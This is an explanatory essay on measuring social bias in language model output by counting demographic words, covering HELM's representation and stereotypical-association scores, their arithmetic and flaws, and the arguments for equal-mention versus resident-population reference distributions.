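# Choosing and justifying groups, word lists and reference distributions when measuring bias by counting words in language model output

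## How a word count becomes a bias score

One way to measure social bias in a language model is to count words in what it writes. A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the generation. A researcher runs the model on many prompts and counts how often the generations contain words tied to particular demographic groups, such as *she* and *mother* for women or *he* and *father* for men. The researcher then turns the counts into shares and measures how far they are from a second set of shares that represents no bias. The result is a single number that depends on which groups the researcher counts, which words represent each group, and which shares serve as the standard.

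Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, built such a count into HELM, a Stanford benchmark that scored 30 models on a common set of tasks for bias, accuracy, toxicity and four other properties. They define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice" and distinguish it from fairness, which in HELM concerns whether a model is less accurate for some groups than for others. Bias in this sense is a property of the generated text alone, so measuring it requires no right answer.

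### The harm behind the count

Representational harm lies in how a group appears or fails to appear, whereas a lender's software that turns down applicants from one group harms them by denying them a resource. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from a common definition in which a system does representational harm when it shows some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Counting mentions is meant to detect two forms of this harm, erasure, where a group is mentioned too little or not at all, and over-representation, where it is mentioned too much. Liang and colleagues look for both in uneven rates of mention.

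Erasure can also take forms that a word count doesn't detect. Corvi and colleagues describe it as language that makes a social hierarchy look simpler than it is, and one of their examples is the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing". A counter with *bisexuality* on its list would record that sentence as a mention of bisexual people. They also distinguish the harm, which is the entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy, from the system behaviour that causes it, which is producing the text.

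Erasure is what social scientists call a construct, a concept that they can't observe directly and have to infer from something they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status. A researcher who uses income to measure status assumes that the two are closely enough related, and where they aren't, income is a poor measure of status. Inferring erasure from pronouns requires the same kind of assumption.

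Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. For example, Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles reduces the random error but does not correct the overstatement.

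A word counter is reliable in that it returns the same number every time it runs on the same texts. Models generate text probabilistically, so a new batch of generations will give a somewhat different score, but larger batches reduce that variation. Reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes. *BiAxisBias* (2026) says validity depends on how a score is interpreted, which is separate from whether it is repeatable. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, says a score with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

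Jacobs and Wallach split validity into narrower tests, several of which apply directly to mention counts. These tests check whether a measure covers every relevant part of the concept, whether its results match those of other measures of the same concept, and whether it predicts what it should.

### From counts to a distance

HELM's name for its basic count is demographic representation. The researcher first fixes the number of groups, *k*, and gives each one a group word list, the set of words whose occurrences count as mentions of that group. HELM has two gender groups, male and female, with 20 words each, and three racial groups, for which surnames stand in. For each group *i* the researcher then adds up every occurrence of every word on its list, over all the generations for a task. Call that total cᵢ. Dividing by the total for all groups gives the group's share of mentions:

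pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

These shares are the observed distribution. The researcher compares them with a reference distribution, which assigns each group a share rᵢ. HELM uses the uniform distribution, or equal-mention reference, in which every rᵢ is 1/*k*, since Liang and colleagues count a model as unbiased in this respect when it mentions all groups at the same rate. The formula accepts any other reference just as well. The score is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

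score = ½ × ( |p₁ − r₁| + |p₂ − r₂| + … + |pₖ − rₖ| )

The factor of one half avoids counting the discrepancy twice, since any excess in one group's share is matched by a shortfall in the other groups' shares. The score is therefore the fraction of all mentions that would have to move from one group to another for the shares to match the reference.

Total variation distance can generally range from 0 to 1, but against a uniform reference over *k* groups its maximum is (*k* − 1)/*k*. A model reaches this maximum when it mentions only one group. That group's share exceeds its reference by 1 − 1/*k*, the other groups together fall short by the same amount, and half the sum is (*k* − 1)/*k*. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and about 0.67 for three. A score of 0.3 is thus 60% of the maximum on HELM's gender measure and 45% on its race measure, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The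 maximum also depends on the reference, because it is always 1 minus the smallest share in the reference. With a reference of 90% and 10%, it is 0.9.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four short generated texts.

| Generated text, in outline | Male words | Female words |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematician leaves his door open so that he can get back in | his, he | – |
| A mathematician wins recognition for his achievements | his | – |
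| Students wait for a mathematician who is preparing for her lecture | – | her |
| A father, son and daughter play soccer | father, son | daughter |

The texts contain five male words and two female ones, so the shares are 5/7 (0.714) and 2/7 (0.286). Each differs by 0.214 from 0.5, the reference share. The score is half the sum of these two differences, which is also 0.214. With two groups and an equal-mention reference, the score always equals the distance of either share from 0.5.

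The score has no sign, so two male words and five female ones would also give 0.214, and a reader needs the underlying shares to know which group was mentioned more. The score is based on words rather than people, so the one man in the first text counts as two mentions. Counting people instead would give four male and two female characters and a score of 0.167. Because the counts are summed over all texts before the division, a long story full of pronouns weighs more than a one-line answer.

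Counts from real output are larger, and the imbalance is often smaller. In *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to answers from LLaMA-2, a Meta model released in 2023, on a question-answering dataset. They counted 3,257 male words and 2,464 female words, a male share of about 57% and a score of about 0.069. They call this a slight bias toward the male group. The formula sets no threshold for "slight", so the label would need other support, such as evidence of how an imbalance of that size affects readers.

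### Counting around a single term

A model could mention men and women equally often overall and still describe every mathematician as a man and every nurse as a woman. HELM's second measure, stereotypical association, is meant to detect this. It uses the same calculation but counts only the texts in which a chosen term appears. For *mathematician*, this excludes the text about the family, and the remaining three texts contain three male words and one female word. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.25. The researcher repeats this for every term on a list, such as a list of professions, and takes the plain average of the scores.

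The term and the gendered word need only occur in the same generation. In "the mathematician thanked her father", *her* counts as female and *father* as male, although only *her* refers to the mathematician. HELM's list of professions includes *nurse*, *plumber* and *physicist*, but also words whose gender is part of their meaning, such as *dad*, *housewife*, *businesswoman* and *policeman*. A model that writes *he* near *dad* therefore adds to its stereotyping score, even though it is using the word correctly.

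Averaging over terms also causes a problem because every term has the same weight, however rarely it occurs. A profession that appears alongside only one gendered word in the whole output scores 0.5, the maximum, whether that word is male or female. With four gendered words, a model that produces male and female words with equal probability would still score about 0.19 on average. Rare terms therefore raise the average even when the model favors neither gender, and readers can't judge that average without knowing how many gendered words were counted for each term.

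With two groups and a uniform reference, no single term can score above 0.5, and neither can an average of term scores. This ceiling helps check published numbers. Doan and colleagues report a stereotypical association score of 0.8556 for gender in LLaMA-2's output and read it as substantial bias, but a score that high cannot have come from the formula they state.

### Where the method came from

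The gender lists predate the practice of counting their words in generated text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words it tends to appear with. They distinguished words that have a gender by definition, such as *brother* and *businesswoman*, from words that do not, such as *nurse*. They used pairs like *she* and *he* to find a gender direction in the embedding, then measured how far the neutral words lay along it. HELM's lists are derived from this paper and a 2018 study by Garg and colleagues.

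Bolukbasi and colleagues used their lists in 2016 to locate a direction, and they warned against simply counting words that occur together. Writers say *male nurse* several times more often than *female nurse*, because they tend to spell out what they think readers will not assume. A raw count would therefore make *nurse* a more male word than *quarterback*. HELM's lists include both *male* and *female*, so its counts have the same problem. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and call count-based measures brittle.

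Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, used gendered word sets to measure bias in text that models had generated. They trained small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, on three collections of news and encyclopedia text. For each ordinary word, they then divided the strength of its association with female words by the strength of its association with male words, and took the logarithm of the result. One version counted only gendered words within ten words on either side, while another gave more distant words progressively less weight. A score of zero means the word leans neither way.

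They also fitted a line that predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text. Before any correction, the slopes on the three collections were 0.40, 0.29 and 0.22, so the associations had carried over from the training text but were weaker. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) adapted this score and also reported the simplest form of mention count, the ratio of male to female words in the output, using 223 pairs of gendered words.

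Liang and colleagues name Bordia and Bowman as the inspiration for HELM's formulas, but they replaced the log ratio with a distance between shares, which allows more than two groups and any reference distribution. They also counted words across the whole generation instead of in a window of nearby words, and dropped a correction for how common each gender's words are overall. Without that correction, HELM's two measures are not independent. A model that uses male words 70% of the time whatever the subject will tend to show the same tilt for each profession, and will appear to stereotype them all.

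### What each choice has to rest on

The arithmetic is fixed, so disagreements about a score are about its inputs. Researchers need to explain whose representation matters, and why, when they choose the groups. Words outside the lists are left out of both the counts and the total, so output that never refers to non-binary people can score a perfect 0 on a two-group gender count. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask researchers to name the social or historical pattern that they do not want a system to reproduce. They find that papers on erasure in language technology often use phrases such as "existing power structures" without specifying which groups hold power and which don't.

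Choosing which words to list is largely an empirical question. A researcher can read and label a sample of generations of the kind under study to find out how often each listed word refers to a member of the group, and how many references to the group use a word that isn't listed. The results may differ between news summaries and children's stories.

Evidence of that sort is not enough to justify a reference distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that establishing erasure requires at least an implicit idea of a better output, and that calling an output better is a normative judgement. In a mention count, the reference distribution serves as that better alternative. Their example is a 2023 study by Schwöbel and colleagues, which measured how likely a model was to complete phrases such as "I am from" with a given country and compared that probability with the country's share of the world's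 English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the probabilities should match those shares rather than, say, each country's share of the model's users.

A researcher may use a reference only as a point of comparison, to describe how output differs from a census or from a body of human writing. The reference becomes a target when someone argues that the output ought to match it, and that argument has to address what a model should write. Jacobs and Wallach observe that disputes over values are often treated as disputes over formulas, which makes them inaccessible to the people the systems affect most. The choice between equal shares and census shares is a matter of values, even though it changes only the numbers used for rᵢ in the formula.

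## The case for equal mention of every group

The simplest view is that a model should mention every group equally often. HELM's default reference is based on this view. Liang and colleagues write that a model that mentions groups equally often "will be deemed to have no bias" in demographic representation.

Other researchers have made equality part of the definition of bias. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, apply HELM's score to models' training text. They count any departure from equal shares as representation bias, which they define as social groups being "not equally represented in the data". They concede that some uses may permit or even require an imbalance, for example to reflect population size, but they use a separate term, population bias, for a departure from population shares. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025),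 in *FairLangProc*, describe a Python package for measuring and reducing bias, and their only example of a reference distribution is the uniform one.

Supporters of equal mention tend to state their view without arguing for it. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) list HELM among the evaluations that supply a reference distribution but no reason to use it as the standard. A defence of equal mention has to start from the rule's strengths.

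### Why equal shares might be right

The moral argument for equal mention is that groups have equal standing. If appearing in the output of a widely used system benefits a group, and no group has a better claim to that benefit than another, then each should get the same share. This view does not require the groups to be the same size. The editor of a schoolbook on world religions may give each religion one chapter without implying that they have equally many followers.

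With equal shares, researchers also don't have to find statistics that others will dispute. A population reference requires a place, a year and a set of categories, and the figures may not exist. Zheng and colleagues, who favour population shares, worked with 12 places but had sources they could match to generated text for sexual orientation in six and for race or ethnicity in only five. Some of their figures cover adults and others cover all residents. Researchers can use equal shares even for tasks that imply no particular place. HELM uses them for both news summaries and questions about stories.

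A third advantage of equal shares is that they do not depend on how the present distribution came about. About a third of chief executives in the United States are women. If a researcher used that figure as the standard, a model that made two thirds of its fictional chief executives men would count as unbiased, whatever has kept women out of the job. In a discussion of dialect, Liang and colleagues write that language technologies need not follow the same norms as people. A supporter of equal mention can extend this point and argue that a model need not mention women at the same rate as human writers do.

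The best argument for equal shares is that they make the omission of a small group visible, which matters to a researcher looking for erasure. A US census table that Zheng and colleagues use has eight categories of race and ethnicity, and the smallest, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, makes up 0.19% of the population. If a model never mentions this group but otherwise follows the census as closely as it can, its total variation distance from the census shares is 0.0019, which is too small to notice. If a model omits the same group and mentions the other seven equally, its distance from equal shares is 0.125.

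### What HELM found in 2022

Liang and colleagues ran the metric on 30 models, all long since superseded. Across HELM's main tasks, bias was low on average and differed little between models, although the team warned that even low levels could do harm. More surprisingly, fairer models tended to have more lopsided gender counts, with an average correlation of more than 0.5 between fairness and gender bias. HELM measures fairness by how well a model's accuracy holds up when researchers change the dialect of a text or the race or gender of the people in it.

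Liang and colleagues call this a clear and surprising trade-off. The test material may explain part of it, because a model that correctly answers questions about a text with mostly male characters will write *he* more often than *she* and move further from equal shares. Models also ranked differently on gender bias than on toxicity. T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but one of the three least gender-biased.

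The race scores were less informative. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, all but three models scored 0.667, the maximum for three groups. The exceptions were Google's UL2 and T5, at around 0.35, and Yandex's YaLM, at around 0.45. A model gets the maximum score if its whole output contains just one listed surname. Liang and colleagues note that the models seldom wrote any of the listed surnames in this task, and they expect the underlying effect to be fairly weak.

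YaLM stood out again when the models summarised news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. Its race score was 0.651, which corresponds to one group having about 98% of the counted surnames. GPT-J had the next highest score, 0.399, which corresponds to about 73%. YaLM also had the highest gender score on those articles, but it was among the least gender-biased models on XSUM, another collection of news articles, so a model's rank could change with the articles it summarised.

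Newer models are also far from equal shares on some attributes. Zheng and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, invent characters and state each one's race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. They counted characters rather than words and measured the difference from equal shares with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1 in the form they used. Averaged over the three attributes, the divergence ranged from 0.462 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.558 for Claude Sonnet 5. These numbers are not comparable with HELM's because the unit, attributes and formula all differ.

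### Who uses the metric now

Researchers can still compute HELM's measures with FairLangProc, an off-the-shelf software package that has a function for each of them. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues list the generated sentences and the group word lists as inputs, plus a list of target terms for stereotypical association, but not the reference distribution.

LangFair, a toolkit from the American health company CVS Health, includes a measure called stereotypical association, with code adapted from HELM. The measure's documentation page, *langfair.metrics.stereotype.metrics.associations.StereotypicalAssociations*, defines the score as the extent to which the average association "diverges from equal representation". Users can supply their own groups, words and target terms, but the page lists no setting for the reference distribution, so anyone who wants a different one would have to change the code.

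Görge and colleagues use the demographic representation score both to measure training text and to decide how much of it to rewrite. On a sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles, they found a gender score of 0.216, with male words making up about 72% of the total. The score was 0.145 in a version of the sample that other researchers had edited to replace gendered words with neutral ones. Görge and colleagues' own software treats equal shares as a target. It estimates how many sentences it must change to bring the score close to 0, then swaps words such as *he* and *she* in that many.

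Görge and colleagues divide religion into five groups and age into three. They give the maximum score as 1 divided by the number of groups. That is correct for two groups, but for five religions the formula gives 0.2 when the true maximum is 0.8.

### Equal groups or equal people

Zheng and colleagues make the main objection, which is that equal mention of groups gives individual people unequal weight. If each group's share of mentions is divided equally among its members, a member of a group of *n* people gets 1/(*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of groups. Someone in a group a tenth the size of another therefore gets ten times as much. In the US census table, non-Hispanic white people make up 57.84% of the population and Pacific Islanders 0.19%, so each Pacific Islander would have about 300 times the weight of each non-Hispanic white person.

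If every group should be mentioned equally, a model that mentions a small group exactly in proportion to its numbers mentions it too little. Zheng and colleagues object that no one has shown that any individual member of the group is under-represented.

The equal-mention reference and the population reference are nearly the same for men and women, since women are 49.8% of US residents. Researchers count gender more often than any other attribute, which may be why equal mention seems so natural. The two references differ much more for race, religion and sexual orientation, where group sizes are very unequal.

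The second part of the objection is that the result depends on how the researcher draws the categories. HELM uses three racial groups, White, Hispanic and Asian, each with a reference share of 1/3. If a researcher split the Asian group into East Asian and South Asian, each of the four groups would have a share of 1/4. The combined share for Asian people would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and the White and Hispanic shares would each fall to 1/4.

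Splitting a group can change the score even when the population and the text stay the same. For example, if half the counted surnames are Asian, divided evenly between East and South Asian, and the other two groups have a quarter each, the score is 0.167 when Asian surnames form one group and 0 when East and South Asian surnames are separate groups. In general, splitting one of *k* groups into *m* parts raises its members' combined target share from 1/*k* to *m*/(*k* + *m* − 1). With enough subdivisions, the target share for a single original group could be nearly all the mentions.

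Population shares do not have this problem, because the shares of the parts add up to the share of the whole. Zheng and colleagues prove this for any division into groups that don't overlap.

Official statistics do not settle how to divide people into groups. The census table for the United States has eight categories and the one for Brazil has five, so each group's equal share of mentions would be 12.5% in the United States and 20% in Brazil. Two of the American categories are "some other race" and "two or more races". Equal mention would give these two a quarter of all mentions, although together they make up less than 5% of the population.

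### When the group is what matters

A supporter of equal mention can reply that the standard is meant to treat groups as equals. Erasure harms a group as well as its members, and a group that appears in one text out of 500 may be close to invisible even if that matches its share of the population. On this view, giving each Pacific Islander more weight than a member of a larger group is an acceptable consequence of making a small group visible.

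Some political institutions give groups equal representation. Every American state has two senators, whatever its population, because the Senate represents states. The list of states is fixed in law, and nobody can divide a state to gain senators without the consent of its legislature and of Congress. A researcher who compiles a list of demographic groups faces no such check, so the researcher has to justify the list.

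That justification can be hard to give. Görge and colleagues chose their five religions because they have the most members worldwide, but ignored membership when setting the shares. Their list also leaves out people with no religion. HELM's race measure has no group for Black people, and adding one would lower every other group's share from 1/3 to 1/4. Adding non-binary people to the gender measure would lower the reference share for women from 1/2 to 1/3. Anyone who defends equal mention has to defend each of these consequences or explain why the missing group should stay off the list.

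The reply also fails to show that the shares should be equal, since a minimum share for each group would be enough to prevent erasure. With eight groups and a minimum of 2% each, for example, 84% of the mentions remain to be divided on some other basis. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a rule is not yet a reference distribution, because someone still has to decide which groups it covers, how high the minimum is and how to divide the rest. Once the groups are fixed, equal mention determines every share. That makes it convenient to calculate with, but it is not a reason to think that the groups are owed equal shares.

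### Why the uniform distribution is not neutral

Using a uniform distribution still requires choosing the categories, though it can look like the absence of a choice. One argument for it appeals to diversity. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread out, is highest when all shares are equal, so a researcher who wants the most varied output will arrive at equal shares without naming a reference. But Zheng and colleagues observe that a preference for variety does not determine which categories to use or whose representation is at stake. Philosophers of probability know a similar problem with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should give them all the same probability, because the probabilities then depend on how the possibilities are listed.

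A researcher who chooses 1/*k* therefore assumes that these are the right groups and that each should be mentioned equally often. Both assumptions may be defensible for a particular task, but they are easy to overlook when software applies the uniform distribution by default.

Equal mention is most plausible for fiction with no stated setting. If a user asks for a story about a mathematician, no fact determines whether she is a woman, and no country's population is an obvious standard. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that their prompts ask for invented characters, so no single character can be an error and only the pattern over many characters can be criticized. For gender, an even split is then a reasonable target.

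The case for equal mention is weaker when stories are set in a named place. The census of England and Wales uses five broad ethnic groups, and 82% of residents are in the White group. Under equal mention, only one in five characters in stories set there would be white. A publisher might want that for a particular series, but it would need a reason other than avoiding bias.

The people mentioned in a summary should come from its source document. An accurate summary of a report on a men's football match will contain mostly male words, and a model could balance male and female words only by adding people or changing their gender. Liang and colleagues themselves suggest that measures controlling for bias in the source documents would be more informative for this task.

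Equal mention is even harder to justify in answers about history. All the signers of the American Declaration of Independence were men, so an answer that balanced the pronouns would be false. For the same reason, the word-swapping software by Görge and colleagues leaves out sentences that seem to have political or historical content, which it recognises by keywords and years. Equal mention is easier to justify when the user leaves the selection open, for instance by asking for short biographies of ten scientists from the past. The model then has some freedom in whom to include, but it must still report the facts about them accurately.

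## The case for matching the resident population

One view is that when a user asks for a story set in a particular place but leaves a character's race, religion or sex open, the groups' shares over many such stories should match their shares among the place's residents. In the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, 45% of Brazil's residents are *parda*, or mixed-race, 43% are white and 10% are black, while 82% of South Africa's residents are Black African. The reference distribution would therefore differ by country. In the formula for the score, rᵢ would be group *i*'s share of the residents.

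Under this standard, a model should act as if it drew a resident at random for each new character and gave the character that person's race, religion or sex. A group's share then depends on how many residents belong to it, not on whether a researcher listed it.

Zheng and colleagues defend this standard by first arguing that a census only records who lives somewhere, so anyone who holds a model to it must give a reason. Their own reason has four parts, and a critic can reject any one of them.

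### From a prompt to a census share

When a model is asked for a story about a doctor in India, it has to make up the doctor. Over many requests, it distributes what Zheng and colleagues call "representational possibility", the possibility of appearing as a doctor in the imagined India, which is separate from anyone's chance of becoming a real doctor. The argument for matching the resident population starts from this distribution. Zheng and colleagues restrict the argument to stories about the present-day public world, because a request to reconstruct the past, simulate a workforce or write for a particular audience might call for another standard. They count one main character per text, whatever its length.

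A researcher then has to name the population whose representation counts, state what makes someone a member, and explain why its members matter for this purpose. Zheng and colleagues choose residents because the place in the prompt identifies the society that the character belongs to. They argue that if members of a group live there, anyone who treats that identity as incompatible with the role must justify doing so.

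A target needs such a reason even when the data behind it are good. A researcher could also measure how often each group appears in a country's media, and those figures might cover the same public as the census. Using them as a target would mean asking the model to repeat the media's portrayal of that public. Zheng and colleagues concede that readers need not take "in India" to refer to residents. They adopt that reading as a premise and leave it open to challenge.

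The premise does not by itself justify matching the resident population. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of residents but one in 50 of the doctors in a model's output. The output does not present the identity as incompatible with medicine, so the argument against exclusion does not apply. Arguing that the group should make up a fifth of the doctors requires a further premise about how much each resident counts.

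Zheng and colleagues supply it with a presumption of equality, under which everyone gets the same weight unless someone defends a relevant difference. The role provides no such difference, since "doctor" leaves race, religion and sex open. Let the place have *N* residents, of whom nᵢ belong to group *i*, and give each resident the weight *w*. The group's share is its members' combined weight divided by everyone's:

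rᵢ = (w × nᵢ) / (w × N) = nᵢ / N

The weight cancels, which leaves the census share. That share doesn't depend on the role, so the target is the same for every job. For characters in the United States, the target is 49.8% women, whether the prompt is about a nurse, a cleaner or a chief executive.

Besides equal weights, the derivation assumes that a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, that no one's weight depends on the role, and that every resident belongs to exactly one group. Without the assumption about sums, residents would still have weights, but groups would have no shares. If weights could depend on the role, each role could have its own target. If groups overlap, the researcher has to divide the weight of anyone in more than one group between those groups, or give up on computing a score.

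The lottery also includes children, who can't be doctors or chief executives. A researcher might prefer to draw only from adults, or from people qualified for the job. Zheng and colleagues reply that a target based on potential holders of the role would need its own defence. That is fair, but limiting the draw to adults seems a small change, and it could matter in a country where the ethnic or religious mix differs between children and adults.

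The last step is to find the population figures. Zheng and colleagues use the resident population as a stand-in for the public that the story represents. The match is imperfect even for women and men, because the population sources record sex while a story conveys gender through pronouns and words such as *wife*. They therefore report that comparison separately and exclude it from their main score. Where no source fits, they give no score. For China, they found usable figures only for sex. They think a poor source makes the number less reliable but doesn't weaken the reason for choosing residents.

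### Before a gap counts as unfair

These steps produce a target and a distance from it. Zheng and colleagues do not yet conclude that a large distance is unfair, because that requires two more claims, which they call bridge premises.

One premise is that a model's mix of characters is unfair to the extent that its long-run shares differ from the best-justified target, meaning the one that would remain after someone had considered every candidate population and every way of weighting its members. Someone could instead judge models by whether each group reaches some minimum share, which might rank them differently. The premise also does not account for how often a model reveals a character's group. Two models with the same shares among characters whose religion is known would rank equally, even if one mentioned religion in nearly every story and the other in very few.

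The other bridge premise is that the computed score is close to the ideal distance. The two can differ for three reasons:

- The researcher has a limited sample of stories and not the model's long-run shares.
- The census may be a poor measure of the public in question.
- The researcher may have overlooked a better-justified target.

Having the model write more stories reduces only the sampling error, which is small here. If the six models that Zheng and colleagues tested had matched the residents' shares exactly, chance would rarely have pushed their average divergence above about 0.033. The actual averages ranged from 0.508 to 0.606.

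Zheng and colleagues say they have not ruled out other targets. If several were equally well justified, they would report the spread of scores across them. Their results show that recent models are far from the residents' shares, but whether that is unfair depends on premises they state but do not prove.

### Five models against the US census

Researchers had compared generated stories with a census before anyone set out this argument. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues gave five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships, 1,000 times each. They collected the resulting 500,000 stories between August and November 2023. A typical prompt asked for a story of at most 100 words about "an American student who excels in science class". The title refers to the freedom such prompts leave the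 model. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026 as *Intersectional Biases in Narratives Produced by Open-Ended Prompting of Generative Language Models*.

Their measure of omission is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share in the comparison distribution

A ratio of 1 means that the shares match, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the group's share of the output is half its share of the comparison population. Each group has its own ratio, so a group that a model never mentions gets a 0, however small the group is. The drawback is that the ratios for small groups are noisy. Even if a model matched the census exactly, there would be about a 15% chance that 1,000 of its stories included no one from a group that makes up 0.19% of the population. Shieh and colleagues collected so many stories partly so that they could study small groups.

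The formula doesn't specify a comparison distribution, and the researchers considered using the figures for each occupation or school subject. They chose the census because they wanted to measure how much models leave groups out beyond the effect of social factors that already make classrooms and workplaces unequal. They call the census a "lower standard". Even for someone who wants under-served groups to appear more often than their share of the population, models would first have to reach that share.

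That reasoning holds for groups that fall short, and it makes the findings on race depend less on the choice of reference. White characters made up 71.0% to 84.1% of the total, depending on the model and the subject, compared with 58.9% of the population. No other group exceeded 13.2%, so every minority group was also below the equal-mention reference, which is 14.3% for seven racial groups.

| Group | Median representation ratio |
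|---|---|
| White characters | 1.25 (school) to 1.34 (work) |
| Racial minorities | 0.22 (Middle Eastern and North African, work) to 0.66 (Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, work) |
| Women and men | slightly more women than the reference (1.07 for women) |
| Non-binary characters | 0.10 |
| Couples other than a woman and a man | 0.04 (two non-binary people) to 0.28 (two women) |

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues argue in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study, that the models omit minority groups more than they would if they only reflected society. The racial groups usually appeared in the same order of size as in the census, but the minority shares were too small. This counters the claim that the models mirror the population, though they could still be mirroring their training text.

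The ratios for race are calculated from first names. Shieh and colleagues divided each character among the racial groups according to how people with that name identify themselves, mostly in Florida's voter records. In this data, 88% of people named John identify as White, so a model that called every character John would still be counted as giving other groups about 12% of its characters. This matters most for the smallest groups. Pacific Islanders had the highest median ratio of any minority in stories about work, yet the models wrote almost no names more than 24% likely to belong to a Pacific Islander. Their ratio of 0.66 comes largely from adding up tiny fractions of characters with common names, and a reader would have recognised far fewer Pacific Islander characters than this method counted.

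Half of the prompts added a second character who depended on the first, such as a struggling student whom a star student helps. Minority characters were much more common in these stories, mainly in the dependent role. Across the five models, the name Maria appeared 550 times in the plain school stories and 364 times as the star student, but 13,580 times as the struggling student, or in about 18% of the stories with one. Ahmed was a struggling student 134 times and never a star student. A model's output could therefore move closer to census shares by including more minority characters who need help. Zheng and colleagues accept that a model can match population shares and still portray groups in stereotyped ways.

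### Groups without a census category

In 2023 the US census had no separate category for Middle Eastern and North African people, and surveys usually counted them as White. Shieh and colleagues instead classified 706,165 living people with Wikipedia biographies by country of origin and used the Middle Eastern and North African share, about 3.8%, as the reference.

The ratio of 0.22 for this group therefore compares the stories with a text baseline, an encyclopedia that covers people from all over the world, and not with the population of American residents. Shieh and colleagues expected Wikipedia's Western slant to make these names look more like White ones, but found the opposite. Their reply addresses which names Wikipedia associates with the group, but not whether 3.8% is the right share for a story set in the United States. The category is due to appear in the 2030 census, which should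 make the workaround unnecessary.

For non-binary people, Shieh and colleagues used the Census Bureau's 2021 Household Pulse Survey, in which respondents could describe themselves as female, male, transgender or none of these. They took "none of these" to mean non-binary, excluded the transgender answers and rescaled the rest, which gave a reference share of 1.7%. That figure leaves out non-binary people who ticked "transgender" and includes people who chose "none of these" merely because they disliked the options. Four of the models used non-binary pronouns for fewer than 0.5% of characters, which is low enough to suggest underrepresentation even if the true share is somewhat different from 1.7%. The exception was ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in the school stories, more than twice the reference share.

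The references for couples needed stronger assumptions, because the survey asks individuals about themselves. Shieh and colleagues left out bisexual people, whom they couldn't identify from the pronouns of one couple. They split the "gay or lesbian" share evenly between couples of two women and two men. They divided those who answered "something else", about 2% of the total, equally among the three kinds of couple with a non-binary partner, so couples of two non-binary people got a reference share of 0.67%. They say that assigning the shares another way would greatly undercount these couples.

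The ratio of 0.04 for couples of two non-binary people depends heavily on that split. These couples make up about 0.03% of the couples in the stories. If people formed couples without regard to gender, 1.7% of 1.7% of couples, or about 0.03%, would consist of two non-binary people, and the ratio would be close to 1. People do not choose partners at random, but no data support an equal three-way split either. The low ratios for couples of two women or two men are better supported, although they also leave out bisexual people.

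Zheng and colleagues would give no score in such cases. This avoids invented precision but makes erasure harder to find, because researchers who score only the groups that a government counts will miss any group that official statistics overlook. A researcher can avoid both problems by reporting the group's share of characters without comparing it to a reference, and explaining why no adequate population figure exists.

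A share can be informative even without a population to compare it with. In a University of Washington study (2026), six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 23,800 stories about talking animals. Of the characters, 41% were male, 2% were female and 57% were neutral or had no gender. Talking animals have no resident population to match, but these shares still show that female characters were almost absent. The researchers suspect that AI companies steer their models towards neutral language to avoid gender bias. A score based only on the gendered characters would show that about 95% of them were male, but would leave out the majority of characters, who were neutral or had no gender.

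### Whose population it should be

Residents are only one of the publics that a researcher could choose. Zheng and colleagues list several others, each suited to a different purpose.

| Public | Who belongs | When it might be the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | People who live in the place | Stories about the present-day public world |
| Citizens | People with legal membership | Civic or national representation |
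| Intended audience | People for whom the text is written | Writing for a particular readership |
| Language community | People who share a language | Writing about a language or its culture |
| People the system reaches | People exposed to its output | Testing one particular product |

The choice between residents and citizens determines whether the reference population includes immigrants without citizenship. Shieh and colleagues put "American" in every prompt and took it to mean people who live in the United States, whatever their citizenship. A reader could just as naturally take "an American student" to mean a citizen. The two populations differ most in their shares of groups that include many recent immigrants, and studies of omission are often about those groups.

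For some uses, neither population is suitable. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulated interviews with asylum seekers as one application of language models. A realistic set of invented applicants would match the demographics of people who apply for asylum, not those of residents of the country where they apply.

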